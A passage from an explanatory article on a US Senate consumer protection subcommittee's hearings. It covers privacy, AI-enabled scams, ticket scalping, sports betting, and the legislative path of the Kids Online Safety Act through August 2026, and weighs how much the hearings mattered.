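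The subcommittee held its data security hearing in May 2024, a month after Cantwell and a House Republican released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act, a national privacy bill that also covered data security. The witnesses included the Identity Theft Resource Center, which helps victims of identity theft, and the security company Palo Alto Networks. In July the full committee held its own hearing, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*. The bill stalled in both chambers, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

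Hickenlooper's last known hearing as chair, on 19 November 2024, was about fraud and scams that use AI. One witness was Dorota Mani, whose teenage daughter's classmates had used AI to make a fake nude image of the girl. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had already introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with such images, and it became law six months after the hearing. Mani's testimony may have helped it pass.

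### Blackburn on tickets and sports betting

At a hearing on 28 January 2026, Blackburn questioned Dan Wall of Live Nation Entertainment, which owns Ticketmaster, about scalpers who break ticket-buying limits. She quoted an email in which an executive wrote that the company would "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". Wall replied that Ticketmaster's defenses against bots were "second to none". He also denied any responsibility for speculative tickets, which sellers list before they have them, because Ticketmaster does not allow them.

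These exchanges come from *Blackburn Grills Live Nation Representative on Turning a Blind Eye* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, which naturally favors her side. Blackburn drew on a complaint the FTC had already filed. The hearing gave the FTC's allegations more publicity, but it's less clear that it uncovered anything new.

The hearing "No Sure Bets: Protecting Sports Integrity in America" followed on 20 May. The Senate Commerce Committee's witness list included the head of the casino industry's trade association, Tennessee's sports betting regulator, the chief executive of a company that monitors betting for signs of cheating, and Patrick McHenry, an adviser to a coalition of prediction markets. These markets let people trade contracts on future events, including games.

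Blackburn worried that such contracts work much like sports bets but fall outside state regulation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Consumer Protection Subcommittee Chairman Blackburn Leads Hearing on Protecting Sports Integrity*. She also said over a third of boys aged 11 to 17 admitted to gambling in the past year. Michigan Public's *Senate panel hears testimony on online sports betting, prediction markets* (2026) reported that Cruz attended and asked how to preserve the integrity of sports now that betting on them is legal.

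The panel may also have held a 2025 hearing on doping by Chinese swimmers, a subject that would fit its jurisdiction over sports. POPVOX's *Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, a list of the committee's published hearings, includes the hearing but not the panel that held it.

Blackburn told Fox News that the betting hearing was likely the first of several, but she seems not to have held a second. The committee's announcements from June to mid-November 2026 include at least one hearing by each of the other five subcommittees and none by hers. Her campaign for governor may be why.

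### The privacy hearing in another committee

Blackburn held a hearing on data privacy on 30 July 2025, but in the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which she also chairs (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Protecting the Virtual You*, 2026). She called for a "comprehensive and enforceable" national privacy standard to replace a patchwork of state laws, and said all five witnesses agreed that the need was urgent.

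The witnesses differed on what such a law should contain. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance argued that a federal law should follow all 20 state privacy laws in giving one set of duties to companies that decide how to use personal data and another to companies that process it for them. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, preferred narrower laws. He warned that sweeping ones can entrench the largest companies, and he trusted government enforcement more than private lawsuits, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*.

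Klobuchar agreed that the patchwork of state laws was a problem but blamed the companies for it. She said they had lobbied against a federal privacy law for years and were now complaining that states had passed their own.

Almost any of this could have come up at the consumer panel. Even the two leading senators could have been the same, since Klobuchar, the Judiciary panel's ranking member, also sits on the consumer panel. She noted that the Commerce Committee had already seen bipartisan proposals for privacy reform, but PYMNTS reported that Commerce members had floated several proposals in the new Congress without introducing a bill.

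The consumer panel has no confirmed privacy hearing since "data privacy" entered its title, though the subject kept coming up elsewhere in Congress. The panel's House counterpart scheduled a June 2026 hearing on a national privacy bill, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Examining Legislation to Establish a Federal Comprehensive Privacy and Data Security Law* (2026). In August, the Senate Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee took up the use of personal data to set individual prices, in *Your Data, Their Profit* (2026).

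The title is therefore a poor guide to where privacy hearings happen. It is unclear why Blackburn chose Judiciary, but its privacy panel had covered the commercial use of personal data for years. That made it a natural place for the hearing, and the choice need not mean that she had any difficulty with Cruz. She is also not the first senator to have had both committees as venues. Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary panel after he left Commerce, and Sam Altman of OpenAI testified there about AI in May 2023, four months before Hickenlooper's hearing on the subject.

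### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is the best-documented case of a bill that followed the panel's hearings. Its "duty of care" would require online platforms to take reasonable measures against specified harms to users under 17, including sexual exploitation, eating disorders and addictive design. Platforms would also have to give minors the most protective settings by default.

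| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hearings on children online | The subcommittee |
| February 2022 | Introduction | Blumenthal and Blackburn |
| July 2022 | Approval | Full committee |
| July 2023 | Approval of a new version | Full committee |
| July 2024 | Passage, 91–3 | Senate |
| September 2024 | Approval of a House version | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| May 2025 | Reintroduction | Blackburn and Blumenthal |
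| June 2026 | Passage of a weaker version, 267–117 | House |
| August 2026 | Approval | Full committee |

Only the first step was the subcommittee's. Its chair and ranking member wrote the bill, but any two senators could have introduced it.

According to Next TV's *Senators Push Kids' Online Safety Bill*, Blumenthal and Blackburn met young people and parents who had lost children in late 2022, while pressing for a vote before the Congress ended. They didn't get one. The 2024 vote was on a package that combined KOSA with a children's privacy bill, according to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. Communications Daily's *House Commerce Members Doubt Passage of Kids Online Safety Bill* (2024) reported that by that November, senior House members of both parties doubted the House would pass KOSA before the Congress ended. The sponsors negotiated a new text and won Elon Musk's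 endorsement in December, according to *Blackburn on Fox Business* (2024) from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, but the House never voted on it.

The main dispute has been over the duty of care. Opponents say it is so vague that platforms would remove lawful material, such as information about being gay or about healthy eating, to avoid large fines. They also argue that it violates the First Amendment. In 2025 the sponsors added language to stop the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of protected speech, but House leaders still opposed it.

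The House version, passed on 29 June 2026 as part of the KIDS Act package, has no duty of care. Blackburn called that version "toothless" when the Senate committee approved KOSA on 5 August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). By then the Senate bill had 75 cosponsors.

A second dispute is over whether a federal law should override state laws. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported critics' claim that language in the House package would make it harder to sue social media companies over their products' design. Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, replied that the language was there to protect stronger state laws. In August, Josh Golin of the child advocacy group Fairplay told The Record that the two chambers had resolved the issue (*Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage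 this session*). He may have been optimistic, since Cantwell and Blumenthal had firmly opposed the House language in June.

Blackburn complicated matters by tying KOSA to AI policy. Axios reported that she worked with the White House on a deal to pair children's safety measures with a federal override of some state AI laws. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* described this as reframing KOSA to fit the administration's AI policy. Cantwell objected to linking the bill to "bad AI policy".

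After the August markup, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had to decide whether to bring the bill to the floor. Thune sits on the consumer panel and backed the bill's reintroduction in 2025, but The Record reported that he might not want to use scarce floor time on it. The Senate does not seem to have voted on it since. If the two chambers do not agree on a text before this Congress ends, the bill will die and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

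### Did the hearings matter?

Skeptics have a fairly strong case in KOSA, the bill that followed Haugen's testimony and is still not law five years later. Blumenthal himself has complained, "We don't just want speeches," according to The Washington Times (2026).

More testimony is unlikely to settle the remaining disagreement. Haugen could tell senators what Facebook knew about its effects on teenagers, but House leaders object mainly on free speech grounds, and someone can accept everything Haugen said and still think the duty of care is unconstitutional.

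The evidence that the hearings mattered is stronger for agenda-setting. Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced KOSA two months after Mosseri testified, and the background notes to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, trace the bill to the five hearings. But the notes also credit the Journal's reporting, and sponsors have an obvious reason to emphasize their own hearings. Haugen had already given her documents to a newspaper and a regulator, and would have found an audience without the panel. The hearings probably sped up the bill and helped make it bipartisan, but I would not credit them with much more.

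People outside Congress contributed at least as much to the later progress. House negotiators accepted a tougher test of when a platform is responsible for knowing that a user is a child. The Record reported that bereaved parents played a pivotal role in the talks over state laws. One of them, Maurine Molak, has flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times.

Hearings also leave a public record, but it matters less to a bill's immediate prospects than one might expect. The printed record of the full committee's July 2024 hearing on privacy and AI came out in 2025, after that Congress had ended. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *No Sure Bets* (2026) came out the same year as the sports betting hearing it records, so it could be more useful if Congress takes up the issue soon.

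Bills on the panel's subjects can also advance without a hearing there. At the August markup, the full committee approved two bills on children's use of AI chatbots and one on toys containing AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. All three fit the panel's current title well, but the panel has no confirmed hearing on either subject.

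In 2021–22 the panel considered bills on dressers that tip over, small batteries and equal pay for athletes, and all three became law by early January 2023. They were narrower than KOSA and did not raise the same free speech objections. That probably explains more than the hearings do about why they passed and KOSA did not, since none of the three had a witness as famous as Haugen.
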